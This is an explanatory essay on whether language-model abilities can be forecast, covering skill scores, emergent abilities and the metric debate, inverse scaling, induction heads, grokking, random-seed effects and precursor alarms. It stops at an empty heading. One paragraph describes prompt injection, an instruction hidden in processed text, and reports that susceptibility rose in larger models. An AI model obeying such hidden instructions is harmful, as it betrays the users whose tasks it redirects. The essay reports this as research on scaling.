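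Errors on different curves are not directly comparable, because a reward between 0 and 1 has a different scale from a loss. Zhao and colleagues therefore divide the forecaster's average error on each run by the error from simply repeating the last value seen. Call this ratio *ρ*. The skill score is one minus the geometric mean of the ratios:

$$S = 1 - (\rho_1 \rho_2 \cdots \rho_n)^{1/n}$$

Suppose that repeating the last value gives an average error of 0.40 on one run and the forecaster's error is 0.10. Then *ρ* is 0.25. If the forecaster only equals the baseline on another run, *ρ* is 1 there, the geometric mean of the two is 0.5, and so is the skill. A perfect forecaster scores 1, repeating the last value scores 0, and anything worse is negative. (In the full calculation, Zhao and colleagues also give equal weight to groups of runs from different sources.)

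| Type of run | Best language model | Best program that only extends the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Loss in pretraining and fine-tuning | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Mostly rewards, in reinforcement learning | 0.43 | 0.13 |
| Runs posted by individual users | 0.31 | 0.07 |

The score of 0.66 means that the typical error was about a third of the baseline's. That baseline is easy to beat, because it forecasts that loss will stop falling and loss nearly always keeps falling. The curve-extending program is a more informative comparison, and it did almost as well with no information about the experiment. Rewards in reinforcement learning fluctuate so much that the last value is already a good guess, so a score of 0.43 is harder to achieve there.

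Knowing something about training clearly helped with predicting rewards. Claude Opus 5, the best of the language models on these runs, scored 0.33 without the descriptions and code and 0.43 with them. Zhao and colleagues also trained 72 small networks, and in half of them they froze part of the network after the first 20% of training, so the early curves could not show the effect. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, another leading language model, read a description of each run and picked the one with the lower final loss in all 36 pairs, without inspecting the weights. Always picking the run that was ahead at the 20% mark was right 46% of the time. Understanding the training procedure can therefore improve a forecast even if the trained network remains opaque.

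GPT-5.6 Sol's error on loss curves fell by 39% when it was also given the complete curves of three similar runs. Large developers have thousands of such curves that outsiders never see, so secrecy probably makes outsiders' forecasts somewhat less accurate here too.

None of the forecasters could reliably tell which runs would fail. Zhao and colleagues compared 100 runs that failed with 200 similar runs that did not. When the failure was only 2% of the planned training away, the best language models ranked a failing run as riskier than a healthy one about three times in four, where guessing would be right half the time. They did worse further ahead. If the researchers allowed one false alarm for every five healthy runs, the best general method caught 41% of the failures. A simple alarm did better only because it monitored the same quantity the researchers had used to label many of the runs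 as failures. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the network's outputs and internal measurements, which the loss curve leaves out, may give better warnings. If so, opacity does limit prediction in this case, even for loss.

### What a loss forecast leaves open

A loss forecast holds only for the kind of training used in the small runs. Hoffmann and colleagues never trained a model twice on the same text, but they estimated that a model with 10 trillion weights would need 216 trillion tokens, and a developer who runs out of new text will have to repeat some. The curve does not show this limit. Post-training also changes a model in ways that pretraining loss does not measure, and researchers fit separate formulas to reinforcement learning.

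A more basic objection is that people who use a language model care whether it can fix a program or summarise a contract, not how well it predicts the next token, and that a steady fall in loss doesn't guarantee it will keep gaining such abilities. It's true that the formula predicts only loss, though lower loss usually comes with better performance. Chinchilla's predicted loss is only 0.03 below Gopher's, and it beat Gopher on 51 of the 57 subjects in MMLU. Nobody could have worked that out from the two loss figures, or that Chinchilla would do worse on four subjects, including college mathematics and formal logic, and produce toxic text about as often.

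A model can gain an ability with almost no change in its loss. Suppose that one token in every 10,000 is the answer to an addition problem, and that a larger model raises the probability of the right answer from 0.1 to 0.9. The larger model usually succeeds at addition where the smaller one usually failed, but its loss is lower by only (ln 9)/10,000, or about 0.0002. In one of Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the final losses of runs that differed only in their random seed typically varied by about 0.006, nearly 30 times as much. A forecaster could predict the loss to within 0.006 and still not know whether the model had learned to add.

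## Abilities that appeared suddenly in larger models

GPT-3's score on three-digit addition jumped between its smaller and larger versions. Many researchers concluded from this and similar results with other models that nobody can predict what a larger model will be able to do.

People who discuss these episodes often confuse three properties. A change is *sudden* if scores rise a lot over a small range of scale. It is *surprising* if people at the time expected something else. It is *unforeseeable* if nobody could have predicted it from the evidence then available. A sudden change can still be foreseeable, like a solar eclipse, which astronomers can predict to the second.

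### Jumps in addition, exams and programming

Ganguli and colleagues based their claim about abrupt abilities on three cases:

| Task and model | Smaller versions | Larger versions |
|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition, GPT-3 | Under 1% correct with fewer than 6 billion weights | 8% with 13 billion, 80% with 175 billion |
| MMLU exam questions, Gopher (guessing gives 25%) | Under 30% with fewer than 6 billion weights | 60% with 280 billion |
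| Writing short programs, a Google model | 6% with 68 billion weights | 13% with 138 billion |

Addition is the most striking of the three. The programming score hardly moved while the models grew a hundredfold, then doubled, but only from a low base. The exam result is hard to interpret because Ganguli and colleagues give no score for any version of Gopher between 6 billion and 280 billion weights. The score could have risen steadily or jumped suddenly over that more than 40-fold increase in size.

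### The catalogue of emergent abilities

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of such cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They also gave the usual definition, that an ability is emergent if it is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. On a chart, scores stay near chance until the models reach some threshold of size or compute, and then rise well above chance.

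One example is TruthfulQA, which tests whether models answer truthfully where many people hold false beliefs. Small versions of Gopher did no better than guessing, but the version with 280 billion weights scored more than 20% above that level. Another is Word in Context, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. When given one example, neither GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, nor Chinchilla beat chance, and both used about 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP of compute. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion weights and 2.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, did beat chance.

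For Word in Context, there is also a record of what people expected. GPT-3's developers had suggested that its design might explain its failure, and proposed training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. PaLM succeeded without that change, which contradicted the developers' leading explanation and may have surprised them. For most of the other abilities, Wei and colleagues list sizes and scores but no earlier forecasts, so it is hard to tell how surprised anyone was.

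Wei and colleagues infer from their definition that nobody can predict emergent abilities simply by extrapolating the performance of smaller models. This is true of the scores, since extrapolating from chance-level results only predicts more chance-level results. But a forecaster may have other evidence. Wei and colleagues themselves named candidates for future emergence, though they could not say when these abilities would appear. The candidates included dozens of tasks on which even the largest models of 2022 scored no better than chance, many of them involving abstract reasoning, such as chess or difficult mathematics.

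The thresholds also depended on much more than size. On 14 tasks, a version of PaLM with 62 billion weights did better than chance, while two larger models, GPT-3 (175 billion) and Google's LaMDA (137 billion), did not. Wei and colleagues suggest that better training data and differences in design may explain this. Researchers also found that extra training on written instructions helped only models with at least 68 billion weights and made small ones worse, but a second group soon got similar behaviour from a model with 11 billion.

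Arithmetic is the most extreme example of how the model size needed for an ability depends on the training and prompting method. GPT-3 needed 175 billion weights to add four- or five-digit numbers from a few examples in the prompt. When other researchers trained models to write out the intermediate steps, this began to help with eight-digit addition at 40 million weights. A forecast that an ability will arrive at 100 billion weights therefore applies to one method, and it can fail as soon as somebody finds a better one.

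### The measurement objection

Wei and colleagues noted that strict scoring might hide gradual progress. For six tasks in BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, they measured the loss on the correct answers. The loss fell even among small models whose scores stayed near chance. They did not think this explained the jumps, and they could not use it to predict where a jump would come.

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that sudden jumps in ability may come from the scoring method, while the model's underlying performance improves steadily.

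Suppose that the loss on each token of an answer falls as a power law as the number of weights, *N*, grows. Because the loss on a token is −ln *p*, the probability of getting that token right is

$$p = e^{-(N/c)^{\alpha}}$$

where *c* is a constant and α is negative. This probability rises smoothly towards 1. Now suppose that the answer has *k* tokens and the researcher gives credit only if all of them are right. If mistakes on different tokens are independent, the chance of a fully correct answer is

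$$\text{accuracy} = p^{k}$$

For an answer of ten tokens, this gives:

| Chance that each token is right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.60 | 4 | 0.6% |
| 0.70 | 3 | 2.8% |
| 0.80 | 2 | 10.7% |
| 0.90 | 1 | 34.9% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90.4% |

Between 0.50 and 0.90, the average number of wrong tokens falls by one with each row. The first of these steps raises accuracy by half a percentage point, and the fourth raises it by 24 points. A plot of only the last column therefore looks flat at first and then climbs steeply.

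Small tests make the flat part of the chart look flatter than it is. A model with an accuracy of 0.1% will usually score zero on a test of 200 questions. Developers also train few very large models, so the chart may have only one or two points where scores rise.

The GPT-3 addition scores fit this account fairly well. If the three digits of an answer are equally hard and independent, accuracies of 1%, 8% and 80% on whole answers correspond to about 22%, 43% and 93% per digit. The average number of wrong digits then falls from 2.4 to 1.7 to 0.2. This change is less abrupt than the rise in accuracy but still fast, since the models grew only about thirtyfold across these scores.

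The assumption of independence also matters. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that it is false but defend it as a good enough approximation. At the opposite extreme, a model might either carry out the whole procedure correctly or get every token wrong. Its accuracy would then equal *p*, so a jump in accuracy would be a jump in the underlying ability.

### Tests on arithmetic, BIG-bench and images

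Schaeffer and colleagues first tested their explanation on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition, using the four publicly available sizes of GPT-3 (350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion weights). Accuracy on longer answers jumped with model size, as others had reported. But when the researchers scored the same outputs by edit distance, the number of tokens someone would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer, performance improved smoothly with size. When they tested the models on many more questions, even the smallest scored above chance, and accuracy fell with answer length roughly as the formula implies.

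This is good evidence that the jump in GPT-3's arithmetic came largely from the scoring method. It also suggests that people might have foreseen the jump, because a larger test would have detected progress in the small models' answers.

For BIG-bench, Schaeffer and colleagues mostly had to rely on published scores. They measured suddenness by dividing the gap between a model family's best and worst scores by its typical change from one size to the next. A family that scores 0%, 10%, 20% and 30% gets a value of 3, while one that scores 0%, 1%, 2% and 50% gets 50. At most 5 of the 39 scoring methods they examined showed signs of emergence. In a separate list of emergent abilities that Wei had compiled by hand, more than 92% of the cases used one of two scoring methods. One gives credit only for an exact match with the right answer, and the other only if the model rates the right option highest.

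The 92% figure is harder to interpret without knowing what share of BIG-bench tasks use those two scoring methods. If most do, most jumps would appear under them whatever the cause. The paper's point about chance is harder to rebut. BIG-bench has about 220 tasks, 40 scoring methods and 10 model families, and a search through the nearly 90,000 combinations will find some jumps by chance.

Finally, Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately created jumps in image networks, where nobody had reported any. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell steadily as the networks grew. When they instead counted the share of images with an error below a fixed cutoff, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly. They got the same effect when they counted a network as successful only if it classified several handwritten characters in a row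 without a mistake. These experiments show that the choice of scoring method can produce a jump, but not how many of the jumps in language models arose this way.

In an interview with Stanford HAI, Schaeffer said that the mirage exists only because of the choice of metric. This goes further than the paper, which describes some claimed abilities as mirages and explicitly leaves open whether language models can have emergent abilities of other kinds.

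### When the whole answer has to be right

Some critics accept the mathematics but don't think it makes the jumps unreal. Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* reports Wei's reply that for abilities like arithmetic, only the right answer matters. Koyejo argued for partial credit because 376 is a much better answer to 100 plus 278 than −9.34 is. Partial credit is reasonable for studying how models learn, but both answers are wrong, so someone who needs the correct sum, such as an accountant, can't use either.

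Wei is right that a model can suddenly become useful. If a task has ten steps and one mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 70% of the time is nearly useless, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time can do the job. The same would be true for someone attempting a cyberattack with many steps. But a developer who had measured the model's accuracy on single steps could have predicted the change.

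Forecasters still may not have been able to predict the jump precisely, because a small error in predicted accuracy per token becomes a large error over a whole answer. Suppose a forecaster predicts that the next model will have a 0.90 chance of getting each token right, and this is off by at most 0.03. That is a good forecast, but the model's accuracy on a ten-token answer could still be anywhere from 25% to 48%. Longer answers require an even more precise forecast. Over 100 tokens, a model with a 0.98 chance per token would be right 13% of the time, while one with a 0.995 chance would be right 61% of the time.

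Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta Magazine that the abilities are still unpredictable in one sense, because Schaeffer and colleagues do not explain how to tell in advance which metrics will show abrupt improvement, or when. CSET's objection also applies, because Schaeffer and colleagues chose the smoother scoring after others had reported the jump. Researchers have since tried to predict large models' scores from finer measures of small models.

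### Jumps that survive smoother scoring

Both of these replies are compatible with smooth growth in the underlying ability, but other researchers dispute that the growth is smooth. Alex Tamkin, a researcher at Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine that the literature still shows jumps with continuous metrics and on tasks with only one step. Wei and colleagues had made a similar point about multiple-choice tests, where the answer is a single choice, so errors can't compound across a chain of tokens. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that multiple-choice scoring has its own cutoff, since a model gets no credit for raising the probability of the right option until that option becomes the most probable one.

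In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained three models, with 1.5 billion, 6 billion and 32 billion weights, on up to 3 trillion tokens each. They recorded each model's loss and its scores on 12 English and Chinese tests at regular intervals during training. Models of different sizes with the same loss got about the same scores, so loss predicted performance better than size did.

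Scores on eight of the tests improved from the beginning as the loss fell. Scores on the other four stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to rise. Two of those four were exam collections, MMLU and a Chinese equivalent called C-Eval. The others were GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, and its Chinese translation, so the shared threshold comes from only two kinds of task. Multiple-choice format alone doesn't explain the flat stretch, because scores on a multiple-choice reading test rose from the start. Du and colleagues think scores on the four tests rose later because those tests are harder.

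They then rescored the two exams with continuous metrics. The probability that a model gave to the right option stayed flat above the threshold and rose below it, just as accuracy did. The Brier score, which Schaeffer and colleagues had used, is more complicated. For each question it adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth:

$$\text{Brier score} = \sum_{j}(y_j - \hat{y}_j)^2$$

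Here *y<sub>j</sub>* is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others, and *ŷ<sub>j</sub>* is the model's probability for option *j*. A lower score is better. On a test with four options that are right equally often, a model that always puts all its probability on A scores 1.5 on average. One that gives every option a probability of 0.25 scores 0.75. The second score is much better, but neither model has learned anything about the questions. Du and colleagues found that the Brier score improved before the loss reached the threshold, but was no better than 0.75 until then.

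Du and colleagues apply the same reasoning to Schaeffer and colleagues' test on LaMDA, in which jumps on four BIG-bench tasks disappeared under the Brier score. By their reconstruction, only the largest LaMDA model did better than assigning equal probability to every answer. They had to guess how the published scores had been calculated, so this is less certain than their own results. Still, they are right that a smooth metric is useful only if it measures the ability in question. In another example they give, other researchers found that models assigned steadily higher probability to correct answers to BIG-bench questions. The probability of wrong answers was rising too, and the two separated only late in training.

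Du and colleagues propose defining an ability as emergent if models with a higher loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it. Performance stays at chance until the loss falls below a threshold η and then improves gradually, so "jump" is a slightly misleading word for this pattern.

Du and colleagues also trained 28 smaller models from scratch, on at most 500 billion tokens each, and all of them scored close to chance on the four hard tests. A forecaster who had only those scores could not have worked out at what point they would start to rise. This is probably the best example in the literature of an ability that could not be foreseen from test results. Training the models further on the task or taking measurements inside the network might have given some warning, but Du and colleagues did not try either.

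Once one model has crossed the threshold, the position is better. If a developer keeps the data and the design the same, they can forecast the loss of a planned model and check whether it will fall below η. For a fixed amount of data, Du and colleagues derive the size at which this happens:

$$N = N_0\,(\eta - L_\infty)^{-1/\alpha}$$

*L*<sub>∞</sub> is the loss that remains however large the model is, and *N*<sub>0</sub> and α are positive constants from the scaling law. When the threshold is close to *L*<sub>∞</sub>, a small change in the threshold greatly changes the required model size. If α is 0.35, halving the gap between them from 0.4 to 0.2 means the model has to be about seven times as large.

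The figure of 2.2 is meaningful only within these experiments, because loss depends on the text and on how a developer splits it into tokens. It isn't comparable with Chinchilla's loss, for example. Du and colleagues also warn that larger models may have no further thresholds of this kind.

Recent work has not settled the dispute, but it has made the all-or-nothing positions harder to defend. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, concludes that continuous metrics smooth out some jumps but that others remain, for example as differences between training runs with different random seeds. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) accepts the criticism of pass-or-fail scoring and looks for abrupt changes in continuous quantities instead. It reports that several of these, including word length and measures of vocabulary, change abruptly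 together in small models, and treats this as evidence of a real reorganisation. If so, small models can change suddenly too. But an abrupt change in vocabulary is very different from an ability that people would want to forecast, such as writing a working program.

### Larger models that did worse, then better

Although strict scoring can exaggerate an improvement, it can't explain why a larger model would score worse than a smaller one. In the ten-token example, the chance of a correct answer rises whenever the chance of getting each token right does, so if the larger model scores lower, its answers must be worse in some way.

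The Inverse Scaling Prize was a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones. One of the winning tasks, hindsight neglect, asks whether a person was right to take a bet. Suppose a woman accepts a bet with a 90% chance of losing £100 and a 10% chance of winning £10, and she happens to win. The right answer is that she should have refused, because the bet loses £89 on average. However, the prompt first gives several solved examples in which every good bet wins and every bad bet loses. From these examples, a model can learn either the intended rule of judging a bet by its odds or the misleading rule of judging it by its result.

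Performance on this task had fallen as models grew, but OpenAI found that GPT-4 reversed the trend. Extending the trend line, the simplest method of forecasting, would have predicted that GPT-4 would do worse than its predecessors. It isn't clear that scale caused the recovery, because OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4's size. *Inverse Scaling* (2023), the report on the contest, accepts the result but leaves open whether GPT-4 belongs to the same series as the earlier models.

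*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reports that on 6 of 11 tasks from the Inverse Scaling Prize contest, performance fell as models got larger, then rose again once they were large enough. One proposed explanation is that these tasks contain an easier task that distracts from the real one. A small model can do neither, so it guesses. A medium-sized model does the easier task and confidently gives the wrong answer, while a large model can do the real task.

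With this explanation, a forecaster could expect some reversals but not predict the model size at which they would occur. The explanation also gives a reason to try other prompts before believing a downward trend. Part of the decline came from how the researchers had prompted the models. When they added a single worked example to the prompt, the trend on every task that had shown a decline became flat or U-shaped. When they also added intermediate reasoning steps, performance on many of the U-shaped tasks improved steadily with size.

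Performance can also improve with scale and then get worse. In prompt injection, someone hides an instruction in the text a model is processing, and the model is supposed to ignore it. In the contest's version of this task, performance rose with model size at first and then fell. A developer who had tested only the smaller models would have expected larger ones to keep improving. *Inverse Scaling* describes susceptibility to these attacks as a weakness that seems likely to keep growing with scale.

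## What happens inside a network when an ability appears

Unlike Du and colleagues, some researchers have taken measurements inside their networks, mostly networks small enough to train hundreds of times. These measurements allow a fairly direct test of the argument from opacity. If researchers can predict an ability from a network's internals when they can't predict it from the network's scores and loss, then opacity was part of what made the ability hard to predict.

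### Induction heads

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of network that moves information between tokens through components called attention heads. At each token, a head assigns weights to that token and the earlier ones. The weights add up to 1, and the head passes on information from each token in proportion to its weight. These weights make up the head's attention pattern. The pattern is close to uniform at the start of training, but training can concentrate it on particular tokens, such as the previous one.

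Two attention heads in different layers can work together to continue repeated text. Suppose a letter mentions "Lena Okafor" and, a page later, "Lena" again. At each position, a previous-token head in the earlier layer records which token came just before, so the position of "Okafor" stores the fact that "Lena" came before it. At the second "Lena", an induction head in the later layer attends to positions where the recorded token matches the current one. It therefore attends to "Okafor" and raises the probability that this name comes next. This works for any pair of tokens, even a pair that never occurred in the training data.

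*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) examines how this mechanism forms. Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning, meaning how much a model benefits from the text it has already processed, by subtracting the loss on the 50th token of a text from the loss on the 500th. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, explains this measure. The difference changed sharply between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, and induction heads formed in the same window. The overall loss curve showed only a small bump. Olsson and colleagues checked that no scheduled change in the training settings coincided with the window, and they saw the same change when they trained some small models on different data.

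To test whether the mechanism causes the ability or merely appears at the same time, the researchers also altered the network's design so that a single layer could do the work of both heads. One-layer models then acquired this kind of in-context learning, which they otherwise never do, and deeper models acquired it earlier. This is good evidence that one-layer models had lacked the ability because they lacked the mechanism.

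Induction heads explain only part of GPT-3's ability to learn a task from examples. Barez and colleagues cite research in which some induction heads later turn into a different type of head that matters more for this ability. They also report that, in controlled experiments, many heads develop gradually and their effects add up to a sharp change. A researcher who measures individual heads may therefore see progress before the ability is visible.

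### Grokking

In *Grokking* (2022), Power, Burda and colleagues described an even more extreme delay. They trained small networks on computer-generated tables of calculations, such as addition on a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2. The networks saw part of a table during training and had to fill in the rest. Some networks memorised their training examples but scored at chance on the others for a long time before rising to a perfect score. The smaller the training set, the longer this took.

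An observer who sees only scores has almost nothing to go on during the flat stretch, because the training examples are already right and the test answers are still guesses. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out exactly how the finished networks add. They turn numbers into angles. On a 12-hour clock each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 and 5 become 270 and 150. The sum is 420 degrees, or one full turn plus 60, which is 2 o'clock. The networks combine the angles with identities such as

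$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x \cos y - \sin x \sin y$$

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the network's method, they could measure how far it had developed at earlier points in training. The method developed steadily while the test score stayed flat, and the score jumped late, as training removed the memorised answers. They call this kind of quantity a "progress measure" because it changes continuously even when behaviour changes suddenly.

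This shows that a network's weights can give warning of an ability when its scores do not. But Nanda and colleagues found the warning by analysing a network that already had the ability, which nobody can do for an ability that no model has yet. Still, understanding how networks learn can sometimes help researchers predict new effects. Barez and colleagues describe a theory of grokking as a competition between memorising and a general method. Researchers used it to correctly predict several effects, including one in which a network loses the general method again.

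Grokking depends heavily on how people train the network. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) used an explanation based on the overall size of the weights to produce grokking with images, language and molecules, and to eliminate it in arithmetic. Language models train on far more data than the networks in grokking experiments and make far fewer passes over it. Barez and colleagues conclude that nobody has shown that the numerical results on grokking carry over to large-scale pretraining.

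### How sudden skills can add up to a smooth loss

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, offer a mathematical account of why loss can fall smoothly while single abilities jump, as Ganguli and colleagues had observed. They suppose that a network's knowledge consists of separate skills, or quanta, each of which it either has or lacks, and that it learns the most frequently used skills first. They also suppose that the frequency of use falls as a power law, so that the *k*-th most common skill comes up in proportion to

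$$p_k \propto k^{-(1+\alpha)}$$

If every skill lowers the loss by the same amount wherever it applies, a model with the first *n* skills has an avoidable loss proportional to the total frequency of the ones it lacks:

$$L - E \propto \sum_{k>n} k^{-(1+\alpha)} \approx \frac{n^{-\alpha}}{\alpha}$$

If the number of skills also grows in proportion to the number of weights, this is the model-size term in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula. Each skill appears suddenly, but there are so many skills, and most are so rare, that the total looks smooth.

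On these assumptions, a forecaster could estimate how large a model has to be to learn a particular skill. With α at 0.35, a skill that is ten times rarer than another requires a model about 5.5 times as large. The hard part is identifying the skill and measuring how often it is needed to predict the training text.

The evidence for the theory is mixed. Michaud and colleagues confirmed its predictions on artificial data. They then automatically sorted a language model's predictions into skills and tentatively found that the skills' frequencies roughly follow the required power law. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the theory usually underestimates how fast loss falls with training steps, though it can be accurate about how loss falls with model size. *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023) describes a similar model that does not explicitly assume a power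 law. Several theories can produce a smooth curve from sudden steps, so the curve alone can't show which is right.

A feature's importance within its task also matters, along with how frequent the task is. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, trained simple networks on a mixture of 32 tasks, each made up of features of different importance. A feature's usefulness is the frequency of its task multiplied by the feature's importance within that task. In theory, a network with room for *N* features ends up with the *N* most useful. A feature with an importance of 0.5 in a task that makes up 1% of the data (0.005) would therefore rank below one with an importance of only 0.02 in a task that makes up 40% (0.008).

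The experiments matched this. Small networks learned a little of a rare task each time it appeared, then lost it as training on common tasks overwrote it, while larger networks retained it until the next example. Huang and colleagues also inserted new tasks into the training text of language models with 4 million to 4 billion weights, and only the larger ones learned the tasks that were both rare and complex. A developer who knows the make-up of the training data therefore has some basis for estimating which abilities a larger model will add, but outsiders usually don't have that information.

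### Identical models with different abilities

A random seed is a number that sets the chance elements of a training run, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. Researchers usually train one model of each size, so they can't tell how much of a jump in ability is due to size and how much to the seed. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small networks with hundreds of seeds at each size.

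In the main experiment, networks learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit numbers. At many network sizes, the 200 runs split into some that could handle the longer numbers and others that mostly failed, even though only their random seeds differed. As the networks grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common score jumped at the size where successful runs began to outnumber failed ones.

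If a run succeeds with probability *q*, successful runs score *s* on average and failed runs score *f*, the average score is

$$\bar{A} = q\,s + (1-q)\,f$$

For example, suppose successful runs score 90% and failed ones 5%. If *q* rises from 0.3 to 0.6, the average rises from 30.5% to 56%, but hardly any single run scores near either figure. A researcher with one run per size would see a smooth curve or a sudden jump depending on luck. Some networks also succeeded at much smaller sizes than most did. Training several small models with different seeds could therefore reveal an ability that training only one would miss.

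The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced pass-or-fail scoring with loss, so the scoring method didn't cause the split. To test a language model without training it from scratch 80 times, they took Alibaba's publicly available model Qwen2.5, reset part of its last layers to random weights, and continued training it on news text mixed with MMLU questions. With 10% MMLU questions, the version with 0.5 billion weights split into runs that scored near zero and runs that scored 25% or more. All the runs with 1.5 billion weights scored around the level of guessing or higher. This is weaker evidence than the addition experiment, because the failing runs had mainly not learned to answer in multiple-choice format.

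In a third experiment, on grammar, the training sentences fit two rules for turning a statement into a question, the correct English rule and one based only on word order. Most of the 80 larger networks learned the correct rule and scored 100% on sentences where the two rules give different results, but some learned the word-order rule and scored zero.

This randomness limits even forecasters who know exactly how size affects the odds. When the chance of success is one half, their best forecast before training is 0.5, the same as that of someone who knows nothing. To do better, they would need some sign, after training has started, of which way the run is going.

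Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied what changes inside a language model when an ability appears. They used Pythia, a family of public models with copies, or checkpoints, saved throughout training. They examined five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten models of each size trained from different random seeds. One task was to complete a list of numbers that had already appeared once. All the models at the two largest sizes learned to do this, but some smaller ones never did. The ability appeared at very different times in different runs, though earlier on average in larger models. The probability of the right answer stayed very low and then rose abruptly between one checkpoint and the next.

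At the same time, some attention heads changed from a nearly uniform pattern to a recognisable one, such as attending to the previous token. To test whether this caused the improvement, Baherwani and colleagues took the patterns of 16 heads from the checkpoint just after the jump and imposed them on the checkpoint just before it. With no other change, the earlier model recovered most of the later one's performance. It could already do the rest of the task and lacked only the right attention patterns.

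Experiments with artificial tasks suggest why this takes so long. A network had to work out each binary digit of an answer from three of 16 input digits, without being told which three. Its loss stayed level for long periods and then dropped each time it found one of the combinations. With 32 digits, the networks mostly learned nothing in 10,000 steps. When the researchers biased the attention heads towards the right digits, the long plateaus disappeared. Networks with more heads also did better, perhaps because each head is another chance to find the right combination.

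The patching experiment explains an ability but doesn't forecast it, because the patterns come from a checkpoint that already has the ability. The tasks are simple, and the main results come from single prompts. Different prompts for the same task became solvable at different times, so an average over many prompts may rise less abruptly. Barez and colleagues also cite research in which most abilities appeared at similar stages across random seeds, though a few runs differed greatly, so it is unclear how much this randomness affects large models.

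### Forecasting from a precursor

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tried to turn internal measurements into forecasts that could be scored. The paper is a preprint by a single author, who trained very small networks and chose an ability whose mechanism researchers already understood. The ability was copying repeated text with an induction head, which needs a previous-token head first. That makes the previous-token head a natural precursor. The method has five steps:

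1. Define the ability. Howe treated it as present once repetition lowered the loss on a token by at least 2, in two checks in a row.
2. Measure the precursor throughout training, using the strongest previous-token head in the first layer.
3. Raise an alarm when its score reaches 0.10.
4. Forecast an interval. From 15 runs, Howe calculated that the ability should arrive between 825 and 1,125 steps after the alarm, with an intended 90% chance of being right.
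5. Fix the rule, then score it on other runs, including controls in which the ability cannot form.

The controls are needed to test for false alarms, because an alarm that always goes off would never miss anything. Howe first trained 30 two-layer networks that could learn to copy and 15 controls that could not. Ten of the controls trained on a language without repetition, so copying never helped, and the other five had only one layer, too few for the two heads to work in sequence.

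Among the 30 ordinary runs, copying appeared after 5,650 to 7,400 steps. The rank correlation between the timing of the alarm and the timing of copying was 0.977, where 1 would mean that the runs reached both in exactly the same order. The alarm came a median of 975 steps before copying appeared, about 15% of the training up to that point. Without any information from inside the networks, an interval covering all 30 runs would have had to span 1,750 steps instead of 300.

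Howe also tested how much of this the loss curve could predict. The loss ranked the runs equally well, but it gave a median warning of only 50 steps, even with the loss threshold chosen in hindsight. Early signs of copying in the networks' output were unrelated to when the ability appeared. In this case, looking inside the networks gave about 20 times as much warning as the best available measure from outside.

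The intervals held up in most later tests:

| Runs | What was new | Ability arrived within the interval |
|---|---|---|
| Held back from the first set | Only the seeds | 15 of 15 |
| First fresh set | Wider network, less repetition | 10 of 10 |
| Second fresh set | Different artificial language | 9 of 10 |
| Third fresh set, with a revised rule | Different learning rate | 5 of 5 |

The simple alarm then failed in a test that Howe had designed to break it. In a new artificial language, the previous token helped with ordinary prediction, so training favored previous-token heads whether or not the networks could learn to copy. The alarm went off in all ten control runs, although copying never appeared. Howe then required two signals at the same check: the previous-token head and the first signs of copying in the output. This combined alarm never went off in the ten controls. In ten runs where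 copying did develop, the order of the alarms exactly matched the order in which copying appeared, and the median warning was 1,900 steps.

Across all the experiments, the correct version of the alarm did not go off in any of 33 control runs. If those runs are independent and typical, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 9%, at 95% confidence. The trap language also shows that controls are informative only if they include cases where the precursor is useful for something else.

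The fixed interval broke too. When Howe halved the learning rate or the amount of data per step, the gap between alarm and ability more than doubled. Looking back over 80 runs, Howe noticed that the alarm tended to come at the same fraction of the way to the ability, about 0.84. The revised rule is therefore proportional:

$$1.11\,t_{\text{alarm}} \le t_{\text{ability}} \le 1.36\,t_{\text{alarm}}$$

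An alarm at step 5,000 would give an interval from step 5,550 to step 6,800. This rule succeeded in all five runs of the third fresh set. Nobody knows why the fraction is so stable or whether it applies to other abilities.

In larger public models, the previous-token head also formed before the ability to copy. This was true of Pythia and of two generations of OLMo, the Allen Institute for AI's models. One OLMo checkpoint had the precursor but could not yet copy. However, each set-up had only one usable run, so these models can't show whether the alarm predicts differences between runs. Howe's records of the rules and predictions are public, but no third party registered them, and somebody else needs to replicate the result.

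### Using internal measurements on frontier models

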